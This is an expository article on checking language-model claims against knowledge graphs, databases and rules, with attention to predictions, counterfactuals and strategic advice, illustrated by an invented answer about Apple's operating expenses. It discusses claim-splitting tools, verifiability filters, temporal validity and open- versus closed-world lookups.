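# Checking AI Claims About the Future Against Knowledge Graphs, Databases and Rules

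## How a claim is checked against structured knowledge

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. Journalists and organisations such as PolitiFact have long done this by hand, and Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that one claim can take a professional several hours or even days. Language models have added to the work because they produce fluent answers faster than any editor could check them, and their wrong answers read much like their right ones.

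One family of methods compares a model's answer with structured knowledge, which is information that people have already put into a form a program can search or calculate with. This structured knowledge, called the *record*, can be a knowledge graph, a database or a set of formal rules. The *checker* is the whole system that compares the answer with the record and returns verdicts. It handles one *claim* at a time. A claim is a single assertion from the answer, worded so that a reader could judge it without the rest of the answer.

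Researchers built these checkers mostly for questions that already have an answer, such as what a company earned or where a person was born. People also ask language models what will happen, what would have happened under other circumstances, and what to do. A model often mixes all of these kinds of answers in one paragraph, in the same tone, and recorded data covers only some of them.

### Three kinds of record

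A *knowledge graph* stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Guo and colleagues give the example (London, city_in, UK), and mention that DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, is commonly used as the record. A triple about Apple might be (Apple, chief executive, John Ternus), since Apple (2026) named Ternus in that role when it announced its results in November. To check a claim, the program turns it into a triple, looks for stored triples with the same subject and relation, and compares the objects. The checker in *DARE* (2026) works roughly this way, and its verdict is false if the claim gives a person's birthplace as A and the graph gives it as B.

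That comparison is reliable for birthplaces because a person has only one, but a company's chief executive can change. A year before that announcement, the object of the Apple triple was Tim Cook, so a checker without dates would wrongly reject a true statement about who held the job in 2025. Some knowledge graphs therefore attach dates to their triples.

A *database* keeps its entries in tables with fixed columns. Public companies in the United States file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, in XBRL, a format that labels each figure with a concept, a reporting period and a unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), a paper about a checker for financial claims, reproduces Apple's annual income statement, the source of the first six rows below. The last row comes from Apple's *Condensed Consolidated Statements of Operations* for the period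 to June 2026.

| Concept | Period | USD millions |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | fiscal 2023 | 29,915 |
| Research and development | fiscal 2025 | 34,550 |
| Selling, general and administrative | fiscal 2025 | 27,601 |
| Total operating expenses | fiscal 2025 | 62,151 |
| Gross profit | fiscal 2025 | 195,201 |
| Operating income | fiscal 2025 | 133,050 |
| Total operating expenses | nine months to 27 June 2026 | 56,350 |

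Two of these rows have the same concept but very different numbers, and the June filing has another figure, 19,075, for the three months to June alone. A claim about "Apple's operating expenses" therefore has to specify a time period before it can be matched to an entry.

*Formal rules* specify how entries must relate to one another. Companies declare some of these rules themselves. An XBRL filing lists the items that make up each subtotal and gives each item a weight of +1 or −1, so the subtotal is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ of its parts. Apple's operating expenses are its research costs plus its selling and administrative costs (34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151). Its operating income is gross profit minus operating expenses (195,201 − 62,151 = 133,050).

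A *solver* does the checking. It is a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic constraints can all hold together. Suppose a model gives Apple's fiscal 2025 operating expenses as 57,467, which is the figure for fiscal 2024. The solver receives the two filed components, the rule for adding them and the model's total, and finds that they cannot all be true. Rules let a checker test a number that is not stored, as long as the numbers that add up to it are. Hall and colleagues' checker, also named VeriFin, is a *neurosymbolic system* of this kind, in which a neural model interprets the language and a symbolic program does the exact checking.

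### From answer to verdict

Guo and colleagues divide fact-checking into finding the claims, retrieving evidence and verifying each claim against it. A language model's answer needs some preparation first because it is running text.

The checker first splits the text into separate claims. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a paper on when models should use outside tools, includes a typical instruction for doing this. The instruction defines a claim as an assertion that could be true or false, and tells a language model to break compound sentences into their smallest parts without adding anything. Checking each part separately helps avoid labels such as "half true", which human fact-checkers have been criticized for using. That label often means only that a politician made two claims and one was right.

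Next the checker discards claims it cannot check. This step, called *verifiability classification*, decides before any search whether evidence could settle a claim. The survey gives two examples of claims that fail. "I woke up at 7 am today" is true or false, but nobody else can access the evidence. "Cubist art is beautiful" is a matter of taste. Working systems exclude more kinds of claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), for example, excludes opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions and any speculation that the text does not attribute to somebody.

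For each surviving claim, the checker looks for matching entries. The verifier in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) must match the entity, attribute, event, observation period and population or scope before it compares the claim with an entry. A claim about Apple's expenses, for example, needs an entry for the same company, line of the accounts and year, in the same unit. Matching can go wrong even when the record is perfect. Hall and colleagues found that their system had rejected a correct answer about fiscal 2025 because it compared the answer with entries for fiscal 2026.

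Last comes the verdict. Most checkers use some version of three labels, and *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a language model write an encyclopedia and then checks the articles, defines them with unusual care:

- *Supported*: the evidence states the claim, or the claim follows directly from it.
- *Refuted*: the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with the claim, as when a claim has a company founded in 1850 and the evidence has 1920.
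- *Insufficient*, which other systems label "not enough information": the evidence is silent on the claim or covers only part of it. Silence never counts as refutation.

Checkers use different names for their verdicts. VeriFin returns "Verified", "Violated" or "Abstain", and *abstention* is a useful general word for when a checker gives no verdict because the record does not support one. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence. In that paper, a claim that still has several parts counts as supported only if the evidence supports the whole claim, and as refuted if any part is refuted. If a model gave both of Apple's expense lines correctly but added them up wrongly, the whole claim would be refuted.

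### Why overseers want such a check

A cheaper way to check a language model's answer is to have a second model judge it. Hall and colleagues compared this approach with VeriFin on 600 questions about company accounts. When Qwen3-30B wrote the answers, the judge model accepted 87 wrong ones as correct (*false accepts*), while VeriFin accepted none. VeriFin also accepted more of the right answers, 304 compared with the judge's 166.

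VeriFin's advantage over the model judge depends on the questions and on which model wrote the answers. When the stronger GPT-5.5 answered the same 600 questions, the judge accepted only one wrong answer, and the difference from VeriFin was not statistically significant. On 403 questions from another collection of financial reports, the judge accepted 31 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers, while VeriFin again accepted none but abstained on about a fifth of the questions. Model judges can sometimes work well, but a judge can make the same mistakes as the model it judges, whereas the figure in a company's filing does not depend on either model.

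The other advantage is that a person can trace the verdict. For every figure it uses, VeriFin records the concept, the period, the unit, and the identifiers of the filing and of the fact within it, so a supervisor who doubts the result can check the source. By contrast, Guo and colleagues warn that a model's written explanation can be plausible and still misdescribe how the system reached its verdict.

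Using a knowledge graph or a database does not guarantee either benefit. *DARE* also uses a language model to weigh the retrieved facts, and instructs it to rely on its internal knowledge if the facts are irrelevant. In those cases the verdict is again a model's opinion, with no contribution from the graph. The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* forbid this: "Do not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge." The difference matters a great deal for claims about next year, because the graph will seldom contain the fact needed to check them, and the fallback could then decide most verdicts.

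Even a fully independent verdict doesn't establish that a claim is true. Most systems assume their source is reliable and treat a claim as true if it agrees with that source, which is why Guo and colleagues often prefer the words "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". If Apple had misstated its research spending, a checker that uses Apple's filings would accept a claim that repeated the wrong figure.

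### An answer about Apple

Suppose someone asks a language model how Apple should approach artificial intelligence, and the reply contains four claims. The reply is invented, but the figures for past years are the filed ones in the table above.

- (a) Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025 were $62,151 million: $34,550 million for research and $27,601 million for selling and administration.
- (b) They will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027.
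- (c) Had research spending stayed at its 2023 level of $29,915 million, operating income would have been higher than $133,050 million.
- (d) Apple should therefore buy AI technology and not build it.

Claim (a) is well suited to the checker because the company, concepts, year and unit all match stored entries, and the components add up to the total. The verdict is "supported", and a line in a filing backs each number.

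Claim (b) is a *prediction*, a claim about what will happen. (With a probability attached, say 90%, it would be a *forecast*.) The model's figures stop at fiscal 2025, and another year has closed since. Apple spent $45.77 billion on research in the year to 26 September 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's annual R&D spending surges 32% to record $45.77 billion* (2026). Selling and administration had cost $22.3 billion by June. If the last quarter resembled the one before it, operating expenses for fiscal 2026 came to about $75 billion, so (b) would hold even if Apple spent somewhat less in 2027 than in 2026. Most people who saw these numbers would expect (b) to come true. But fiscal 2027 runs until September 2027, and there will be no entry to check (b) against until Apple publishes its accounts for that year.

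Apple makes the same distinction in its November release. It states the past year's results as fact but warns that actual results "may differ materially" from its "forward-looking statements". These include the payment of its quarterly dividend, even though the board had already declared the dividend and it was due two weeks later.

Claim (c) is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. The records can't confirm it, although both of its numbers are on file, which makes it look better grounded than (b). The 29,915 is from fiscal 2023, and the 133,050 is from the actual fiscal 2025, when Apple spent 34,550 on research. The claim is about a hypothetical fiscal 2025, so there will never be an entry to check it against, as there eventually will be for a prediction like (b).

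Claim (d) is a *strategic judgment*, a claim that one course of action is better than others for some goal. The reply does not name the goal, and buying technology might increase this year's profit while building it might make Apple less dependent on suppliers. The accounts do not record what a company should do. Later accounts will show how Apple performed on the course it chose, but there will be no results from the course it rejected to compare them with. The word "therefore" also makes (d) look like a consequence of (c), although lower research spending could have raised one year's income and still have been a mistake.

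Only (a) has a matching entry, and it is the claim the person asking could most easily have looked up. The other three contain the advice. What happens to them depends on whether the splitter keeps the "had" and the "therefore" intact, whether the filter drops the claim before any search begins, what a lookup returns for a year without accounts, and how much a solver can infer from the existing entries.

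## Splitting an answer into claims and deciding which can be checked

Before searching for evidence, a checker splits the answer into claims and discards those it classifies as uncheckable. Programs differ widely in how they do this. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) ran several programs on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. SAFE found at least one claim in 98.7% of the sentences, VeriScore in 40.4%, and Claimify, their own program, in 58.3%. All three used the same language model, GPT-4o, so the differences come from each program's instructions to the model.

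### From extracting everything to extracting verifiable claims

SAFE and VeriScore both build on FActScore, a 2023 method for measuring the accuracy of machine-written biographies. FActScore uses a language model to split each sentence into short statements with one piece of information each, then checks every statement against the person's Wikipedia article. It leaves pronouns as they are. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore extracted from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. Nobody could check that statement without knowing who "his" refers to, but FActScore checks it against Flaherty's article.

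SAFE, from 2024, extended the method beyond biographies and replaced the Wikipedia article with Google Search. A search query has to include a name instead of "his", so SAFE added a step in which the model rewrites vague references. Another step is meant to remove claims that are irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues tried SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that this last step removed 11% of the 211 claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

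Neither program tests whether a claim can be checked. That matters little in a biography, where almost every sentence gives a date, a place or a job. In other kinds of text, SAFE produced "claims" such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". It also extracted overlapping claims. One sentence about Longwood House became four claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to the full statement that it is among the best Napoleonic museums in the world, so the sentence counts four times in the final score.

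Song and colleagues built VeriScore to fix these problems. It defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event, such as the founding of a company, or a single state, such as the location of a town. The claim must include whatever details of time, place and relation a reader needs to identify that event or state. The model that extracts claims receives each sentence together with the question, up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to. Its instructions exclude personal stories, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions and advice, and they allow it to answer that a sentence contains no verifiable claim.

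The definition greatly affects how many claims are extracted. VeriScore extracted 2.31 claims per sentence when models continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when they wrote stories. Three raters compared its lists of claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. However, they were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, so a rater who considered predictions unverifiable would have marked SAFE down for extracting one, however well SAFE had worded it.

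### How Claimify extracts a claim

VeriScore does all of this in a single prompt. Claimify splits it into three stages, which makes it easier to see which stage might drop a prediction.

The first stage, *selection*, checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable. The model reads the sentence with the five before it and the five after it, then drops it, keeps it, or rewrites it to keep only the verifiable part. For example, one of the Copilot answers included the claim that an explosion could spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, and the rewritten sentence kept the number but dropped "mind blowing". Claimify runs this stage three times for each sentence and continues only if at least two runs find something verifiable.

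In the second stage, *disambiguation*, the model looks for sentences with more than one possible meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "They will update the policy next year", which leaves open who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year "next year" refers to. Grammar can also make a sentence ambiguous. A sentence saying that AI has improved energy and farming at two companies might mean that AI improved both at each company, or only one at each. The model judges whether a group of readers who saw the question and the context would agree on one meaning. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

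The third stage, *decomposition*, breaks the sentence into separate claims and puts anything the model inferred from the context in square brackets. In an answer about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show whoever checks the claim which words were not in the original sentence.

Claim (a) in the Apple reply, which gives the company's operating expenses for fiscal 2025, should pass all three stages. Claim (b) is "They will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027". The previous sentence shows that "they" means Apple's operating expenses, so disambiguation would cause no difficulty, but selection might because the claim is about the future.

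### Why the three counts are so far apart

To compare the programs, Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label every sentence in the Copilot answers as containing a factual claim or not. Of the sentences they used for the comparison, 63% contained one. The table shows how often each program missed a claim the annotators found, and how often it extracted a claim where they found none.

| Program | Missed sentences with a claim | Extracted claims from sentences without one |
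|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.5% | 93.5% |
| Claimify | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| VeriScore | 32.2% | 2.1% |

SAFE's instructions do not cover sentences that have no factual claim, so the model nearly always produces a claim for them anyway. VeriScore, by contrast, misses about a third of the sentences in which people found a claim, probably because of its narrow definition and long list of exclusions.

Claimify's labels matched the annotators' most often, on 91.8% of sentences. But the annotators' guidelines share many examples with Claimify's own prompts, such as classifying "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as uncheckable. One of the three annotators was an author of the paper, and that author's label settled many of the disagreements. The 91.8% therefore partly measures how consistently Claimify applies its makers' rules. A program that extracted every dated prediction would have scored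 worse on this test, even if each prediction could be checked later.

### What a prediction loses when a program splits it

A sentence about someone's birthplace can be split into claims fairly safely. Splitting a prediction is more likely to change its meaning, which depends on words like "could", "probably", "if" and "therefore", on dates, and on who made the prediction.

A claim can easily lose its date when an answer is split. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reproduces the claims that FActScore's prompt extracted from a sentence about Harrison Ford's birth. They include the full date, but also "He was born in July" and "July is a month". These fragments are harmless because they are true whenever the full date is. But without its date, claim (b) becomes "Apple's operating expenses will exceed $70 billion". Those expenses probably came to about $75 billion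 in fiscal 2026, so a checker could match the fragment to that year's accounts and return "supported". The person asking would then see a verdict on a 2027 prediction based entirely on 2026 figures.

A common quality test would not catch the missing date. Metropolitansky and Larson test for *entailment*, which means that an extracted claim must be true if the source text is true. If expenses exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027, then they exceed $70 billion at some point, so the fragment without the date passes. But the fragment would also be true if expenses exceeded $70 billion only in some other year, so a checker can't treat support for the fragment as support for the prediction. The test should catch a dropped "could", because "expenses could exceed $70 billion" does not entail that they will. Claimify and VeriScore both scored 99% on entailment and SAFE scored 97%, but a method can score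 that high even if many of its claims have lost their dates.

People also read words like "could" loosely. Song and colleagues asked raters to check the claim that certain traits, including eye colour and intelligence, "can be chosen". The best evidence was a page saying that in theory parents could select embryos for such traits. Two raters marked the claim as supported, but the third called the evidence inconclusive because it showed only that people might be able to choose these traits. This distinction matters for predictions, because if a model writes that expenses "will probably" pass $70 billion and the splitter removes "probably", the claim no longer allows for the chance that they won't.

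Metropolitansky and Larson's second test measures more directly how missing context affects verdicts. For each extracted claim, they wrote a version that restored as much of the missing context as possible, searched for evidence for both versions and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdict changed for about one claim in eight from each extraction method (Claimify, SAFE and VeriScore). Some verdicts may have changed only because the two searches returned different pages. Even so, the result suggests that missing context often matters for ordinary factual claims, and predictions usually have more context that can be left out.

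#### Who made the prediction

An answer often attributes a prediction to somebody, such as when an institute says that prices will fall or analysts expect a merger. If the splitter keeps the attribution, the claim is about what the institute said, and a checker can confirm it by finding the institute's report. The verdict will be "supported" whether or not prices fall, and a hurried reader may take it as support for the prediction itself.

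If the splitter drops the attribution, somebody's opinion becomes a plain statement about the world. In Metropolitansky and Larson's evaluation, a sentence about Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed produced a separate statement that light always does so. Einstein was right, so that statement was still true. But the same error would turn an analyst's guess about Apple, quoted by a model, into the model's own forecast.

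Sometimes it is unclear who is making a prediction. One sentence in a Copilot answer cited CNN for the view that solar power is among the best potential solutions to the climate crisis, and also said that it could dominate the US electricity grid as early as ten years from now. The sentence does not make clear whether the prediction is CNN's or Copilot's. The context also did not give the current year, so "ten years from now" had no fixed date. Claimify discarded the sentence for both reasons. That seems right, since a prediction with no deadline and no clear author would be very hard to settle later. But this also discarded the statement that solar power emits no greenhouse gas, which a checker could have examined.

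#### How the steps fit together

Splitting also removes the links between claims. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence states that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases by delivering corrected genes to the affected cells. The extracted claims are that gene therapy aims to treat genetic diseases, that it delivers corrected versions of faulty genes and that it targets affected cells. Each is correct, but they leave out that delivering the genes is how the therapy treats the disease. In the Apple reply, the word "therefore" links (c) and (d). If a splitter removes it, they become unrelated statements, and nobody checks whether (c) is a good reason for (d).

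The loss is greatest when advice depends on several predictions at once. Suppose the reply had defended buying AI technology in five steps: rivals' assistants will keep improving, customers will care, Apple won't catch up alone, a suitable company will be for sale, and regulators will allow the purchase. Suppose also that each step has a probability of 0.9. If the steps are independent, the probability that all five hold is

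$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

A checker that looked at the steps separately would report five claims at 90% each, and a reader might well conclude that the whole argument is about 90% likely to be right.

The steps may not be independent, of course. Without knowing how they are connected, one can only say that the probability of all $n$ steps holding lies between two limits:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i-(n-1)\Bigr)\ \le\ P(\text{all hold})\ \le\ \min_i p_i .$$

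If five steps each have a 0.9 probability of success, the probability that all five succeed is between 0.5 and 0.9. It is near 0.9 if the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and near 0.5 if the failure of one makes the failure of another less likely. Splitting an answer into claims tends to remove words like "because" and "if", which help a reader judge how the steps are related.

Recombining the claims does not necessarily correct this. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compares two ways of combining the verifier's probabilities for separate claims into a result for the whole sentence. One counts the sentence as supported if every claim reaches a set threshold, so five claims at 0.9 would pass any threshold up to 0.9. The other takes the geometric mean, $(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}$, which for five claims at 0.9 is again 0.9. The paper uses these calculations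 to train a splitter on biographies, where it makes sense not to penalise a sentence just for containing many facts. For a five-step argument about the future, both methods would give too high a confidence.

Requiring every part to pass can also make the checker reject true sentences, because the splitter can introduce errors. The sentence about Harrison Ford's birth also correctly described his mother as a former radio actress named Dorothy and his father as an advertising executive. With VeriScore's prompt, the model extracted the claim that Ford's father was a former radio actress named Dorothy, and the checker rejected the whole sentence because of that one false claim.

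*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* requires the model to list any relations within a sentence before splitting it, such as attribution, cause, condition and order in time. The model must then keep those relations in the claims it writes. This should help with a sentence such as "Costs rose because Apple hired more engineers". It will seldom help with a prediction, because an earlier step removes speculation and hypotheticals that the sentence does not attribute to anyone.

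### Full Fact's seven categories

Human fact-checkers had to decide what counts as checkable long before language models arrived. For the 2015 general election, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked". Volunteers who monitored the media could ask a fact-checker when they were unsure. The definition does not specify *when* the assertion must be checkable, which matters for predictions. Fact-checkers would have had to wait four years to check a 2015 statement about spending in 2019.

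Full Fact also found the definition too loose for other reasons, and worked with university researchers on a more detailed one, described in *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018). Eighty volunteers sorted sentences from British political television into seven categories, one of them for predictions. The researchers then considered two ways to reduce the seven categories to "claim" and "not a claim".

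| Category | Share of sentences | Narrow version | Broad version | Found by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | 54.8% | not a claim | not a claim | 90% |
| Other type of claim | 23.3% | not a claim | not a claim | 55% |
| Quantity in the past or present | 9.9% | claim | claim | 79% |
| Prediction | 4.4% | left out | claim | 27% |
| Personal experience | 3.0% | left out | not a claim | 39% |
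| Correlation or causation | 2.6% | not a claim | claim | 13% |
| Current laws or rules | 1.9% | not a claim | claim | 4% |

The narrow version leaves predictions out of the data, while the broad one counts them as claims. Volunteers agreed more under the narrow version, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Full Fact still chose the broad version because its fact-checkers did not want to miss anything important.

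That choice suited Full Fact, which used the system to highlight likely claims in live television transcripts. A person then decided which ones to investigate, and a highlighted prediction took a few seconds to review. In an automatic checker, a prediction that passes the filter goes straight to a program that looks for evidence and returns a verdict, so a generous filter is much riskier unless the later steps can abstain.

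The last column of the table comes from a classifier built to assign all seven categories. It recognised only 27% of the 181 predictions, and four in ten of the sentences it labelled as predictions belonged to other categories. It was a simple statistical model trained on a few thousand sentences, and a current language model would probably be much better at spotting sentences about the future. But a better classifier cannot settle the volunteers' disagreements about what counts as a prediction. Their labels conflicted 103 times between "prediction" and "not a claim", and 42 times between "prediction" and "quantity".

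Even Full Fact's example of the category is unclear. It reads, in part, "the IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5%". The IFS is the Institute for Fiscal Studies, which analyses British public spending. A fact-checker could look for the figure in the institute's reports, or wait and see what happens to school funding, and the two checks could easily give different answers.

### Current rules applied to the Apple reply

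Today's checkers put their rules into the prompts that instruct the model. Four of these prompts treat predictions, counterfactuals and advice quite differently.

*Claimify's* guidelines for annotators exclude opinions, interpretations, advice and speculation about the future. *VeriScore's* prompt excludes suggestions, advice and hypotheticals, and it describes hypotheticals as sentences with "would be" or the subjunctive. The prompt has no rule for sentences with a plain "will".

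A third prompt comes from FactBench, a benchmark for the factual accuracy of long answers. Liu and Wang (2026) reproduce it in *Think Through Uncertainty* and use it to train a model that attaches a confidence score to each of its claims. The prompt generally excludes speculation about the future, but it allows conditional claims of the form "if X were to happen, then Y would occur".

The fourth is the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. It accepts a statement that somebody says or predicts Y, "even if Y is speculative", but rejects the same speculation when no speaker is named.

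The table shows how each rule would probably handle the last three claims in the Apple reply: that operating expenses will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027, that operating income would have been higher if research spending had been at its 2023 level, and that Apple should buy AI technology.

| Rule | (b) Prediction | (c) Counterfactual | (d) Strategic judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | probably rejected | rejected, but its figures might survive | rejected |
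| VeriScore | unclear | rejected, but its figures might survive | rejected |
| FactBench | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Accept if attributed | rejected as it stands | rejected as it stands | rejected as it stands |

Claim (b) is hard to classify. Claimify's guidelines use vague sentences about what AI "could" do as examples of speculation. Under the same guidelines, a checkable statement should be specific enough for a fact-checker to know where to look for evidence. Claim (b) gives a number and a year, so a fact-checker would know to look in Apple's accounts for fiscal 2027, but those accounts don't exist yet. None of the four rules clearly separates a claim that evidence can never settle from one that evidence will settle on a known date. This seems to me their most serious gap, since a prediction like (b) needs to be scheduled for a later check and a matter of taste does not.

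Oddly, the FactBench rule rejects (b) but would accept "If research spending keeps rising, Apple's operating expenses will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027". The plain version is easier to settle, because the accounts will show whether it came true. They can settle the conditional version only if research spending does keep rising. The prompt accepts conditionals because a reader can judge their "logical consistency and plausibility". One of its examples is that the price of gold could drop if nobody wanted gold jewellery any more, which it rates as verifiable based on economic principles. But a reader can judge whether a claim is plausible without finding evidence that settles it.

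Claim (c) passes the filter because it states its condition. Liu and Wang check whether their model's claims are correct using VeriScore's verification step, which looks for support in search results. A counterfactual could therefore pass the filter because it sounds reasonable, and the verification step would then search for pages that confirm it. VeriScore's own extraction prompt would have removed the counterfactual before the search.

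Under the Claimify and VeriScore rules, a splitter might keep part of (c) and drop the rest. VeriScore's prompt includes a worked example in which a writer quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and then suggests that NBA history might have been different had he played elsewhere. The correct output keeps the quotation and drops the counterfactual. A splitter could likewise reduce (c) to the statement that Apple spent $29,915 million on research in fiscal 2023. The checker would find that figure in the accounts and mark it "supported", but the report would omit the argument that used the figure.

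All four rules exclude (d), which is reasonable for advice with no stated goal. Evidence that accompanies such advice can still be kept. In an example from Claimify's instructions, a sentence beginning with "Therefore" recommends industry events to new businesses and mentions Jane's experience at a networking club. The rewritten sentence keeps Jane's experience and omits the recommendation.

Any of the three claims would pass the fourth rule if it were attributed to someone. "Analysts say Apple should buy AI technology" is a factual claim about analysts, and one published note might be enough to support it. Claimify's prompt also allows this, keeping a sentence that says some economists anticipate a regulation will double production costs. The rule is sensible because what people have predicted is a matter of record, but it lets a model make its own advice look better checked by attributing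 it to someone else.

Discarding a claim is also less visible than abstaining on it. If the checker keeps all four Apple claims and abstains on three, its coverage is 25%, so the person asking can see that most of the reply went unchecked. If the filter removes those three first, the checker can report that it verified every claim it examined. The discarded claims are also left out of the model's score.

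### What people ask a fact-checker

Predictions matter here because people sometimes want them checked. For *What do people want to fact-check?*, Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026) collected 2,473 statements from 457 people who used an AI fact-checking application and could submit anything they were unsure about. About 8.7% of the statements were about the future, and 21.4% were unverifiable, including moral judgments and speculative predictions.

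The application still scored statements that nobody could check directly. It searched the web and had a language model score each statement from 0 (unsupported or false) to 1 (well supported or true), with values near 0.5 for mixed or uncertain evidence. Statements about the future averaged 0.46 and unverifiable ones 0.40, compared with 0.61 for directly checkable statements.

An average of 0.46 could come from many scores near 0.5, which would suggest uncertainty, or from a mixture of very high and very low ones. The scale itself is a bigger problem, because a person who submits a prediction and gets 0.1 cannot tell whether the evidence points against it or there is no evidence. Most checkers use a three-label system, in which the first case would be "refuted" and the second "insufficient".

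The percentages depend heavily on how Ghafouri and colleagues defined the groups. A single language model, GPT-OSS-20B, assigned all the labels, and nobody checked them. Its instructions were to choose "unverifiable" in most borderline cases between that and "indirectly verifiable". The instructions also included the same two example sentences for directly and indirectly verifiable claims, apparently by mistake. One example of an unverifiable claim was that JD Vance will run for president in 2028, which will be checkable by the end of that year. The "future" group also included statements that something "might" or "could" happen, which may never be settled. The share of unverifiable statements would probably have been smaller if the rules had separated claims that can't be checked yet from claims that can never be checked.

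The comparison with FEVER, a widely used collection of Wikipedia-based claims for training and testing fact-checking systems, is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues had the same model label 2,500 FEVER claims with the same instructions, so any general bias in the labels should affect both sets. Only 3.1% of the FEVER claims were unverifiable, and 0.5%, or about a dozen, were about the future. A checker that got every one of these predictions wrong would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

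## Looking up a future date in a knowledge graph or database

A prediction that gets past the filter goes to the lookup, where the checker turns it into a query and compares the result with the claim. Claim (b), that Apple's operating expenses will exceed $70 billion in fiscal 2027, is easy to turn into a query because it includes a company, an amount and a year. No record holds the answer yet, but the checker could still return "supported" or "refuted", depending on how it writes the query.

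### From a claim to a query

Records use codes and fixed labels, so the checker first has to translate the claim into them. In Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that volunteers edit, Apple the company is Q312 and the fruit is Q89. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, a program that checks triples using Wikidata. SHARP searches for an exact match to the name or, if there is none, picks the entry with the closest meaning. It finds the code for the relation in the same way, then writes a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs. Mistakes in identifying the entity caused 14 of SHARP's 63 errors on one set of test triples.

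A query to a database of company accounts might look like this in SQL, the usual language for databases:

```
SELECT value FROM accounts
WHERE company = 'Apple'
  AND concept = 'Total operating expenses'
  AND period = 'fiscal 2027';
```

With "fiscal 2025" in the last line, the query returns 62,151, which the checker can compare with the claim. With "fiscal 2027", it returns nothing. If the programmer had left out the last line and asked for the most recent entry, the query would return the figure for fiscal 2026, and the checker would wrongly support (b), just as it would if the splitter had dropped the year.

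### When a fact held and when someone entered it

Database designers distinguish *valid time*, the period in which a fact holds in the world, from *transaction time*, when someone entered it in the record. The valid time of the 62,151 figure is Apple's fiscal 2025, which ended on 27 September 2025. Its transaction time is about a month later, when Apple filed its accounts. If Apple corrected the figure in 2027, the new entry would have the same valid time but a later transaction time.

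Knowledge graphs can store valid time by adding a date to each triple. *Beyond Known Facts* (2026), a paper on extracting dated facts from text, uses quadruples of subject, relation, object and timestamp. Wikidata's editors attach qualifiers to a statement, such as "start time", "end time" and "point in time". The page's edit history shows when editors added each statement, which serves as the transaction time.

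Transaction time matters when someone checks an old answer, because the checker should use the facts available when the model gave it. It also helps researchers who test forecasting models on past events to tell whether a model used information from after the forecast date. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a checker that splits the model's reasoning into factual claims, uses web searches to work out when each fact first became public, and labels a claim "leaked" if that was after the cutoff date. Its instructions leave out predictions, so it checks the facts behind a forecast but not the forecast itself.

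Valid time causes a problem when a fact has no end date. Suppose that in November 2025 a graph listed Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive, with a start date in August 2011 and a blank end date, meaning that he still held the job. To check whether Cook would be chief executive in November 2026, a checker might look for every chief executive whose term includes that month. Because Cook's term had no end date, it would include November 2026 and every later month, and the checker would return "supported". But by November 2026, John Ternus had the job.

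Some databases make this mistake more likely by filling the blank with a date such as 31 December 9999. A safer rule is to treat an open-ended fact as known only up to the last date someone confirmed it. Under that rule, the graph could support "Cook is chief executive" in November 2025 but not any claim about the following year.

### What an empty result means

The query for fiscal 2027 returns no rows, and the checker has to turn that into a verdict. There are two standard ways to interpret missing data. The *closed-world assumption*, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named in 1978, is that anything absent from the record is false. It suits an airline's timetable, because a traveller who finds no flight from Oslo to Lima can conclude that the airline doesn't offer one. The *open-world assumption* is that anything absent is unknown, which suits knowledge graphs such as Wikidata,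 where a missing birthplace usually means only that no editor has added it.

A database may hold a company's complete accounts for some years but not for others. Apple's income statement for fiscal 2025 lists all its operating expenses in two categories, so a checker can safely conclude that there was no third category that year. The same database has no expenses for fiscal 2027, but this doesn't mean that Apple will spend nothing. A checker therefore needs to know up to what date the record is complete, and should treat anything missing after that date as unknown rather than false.

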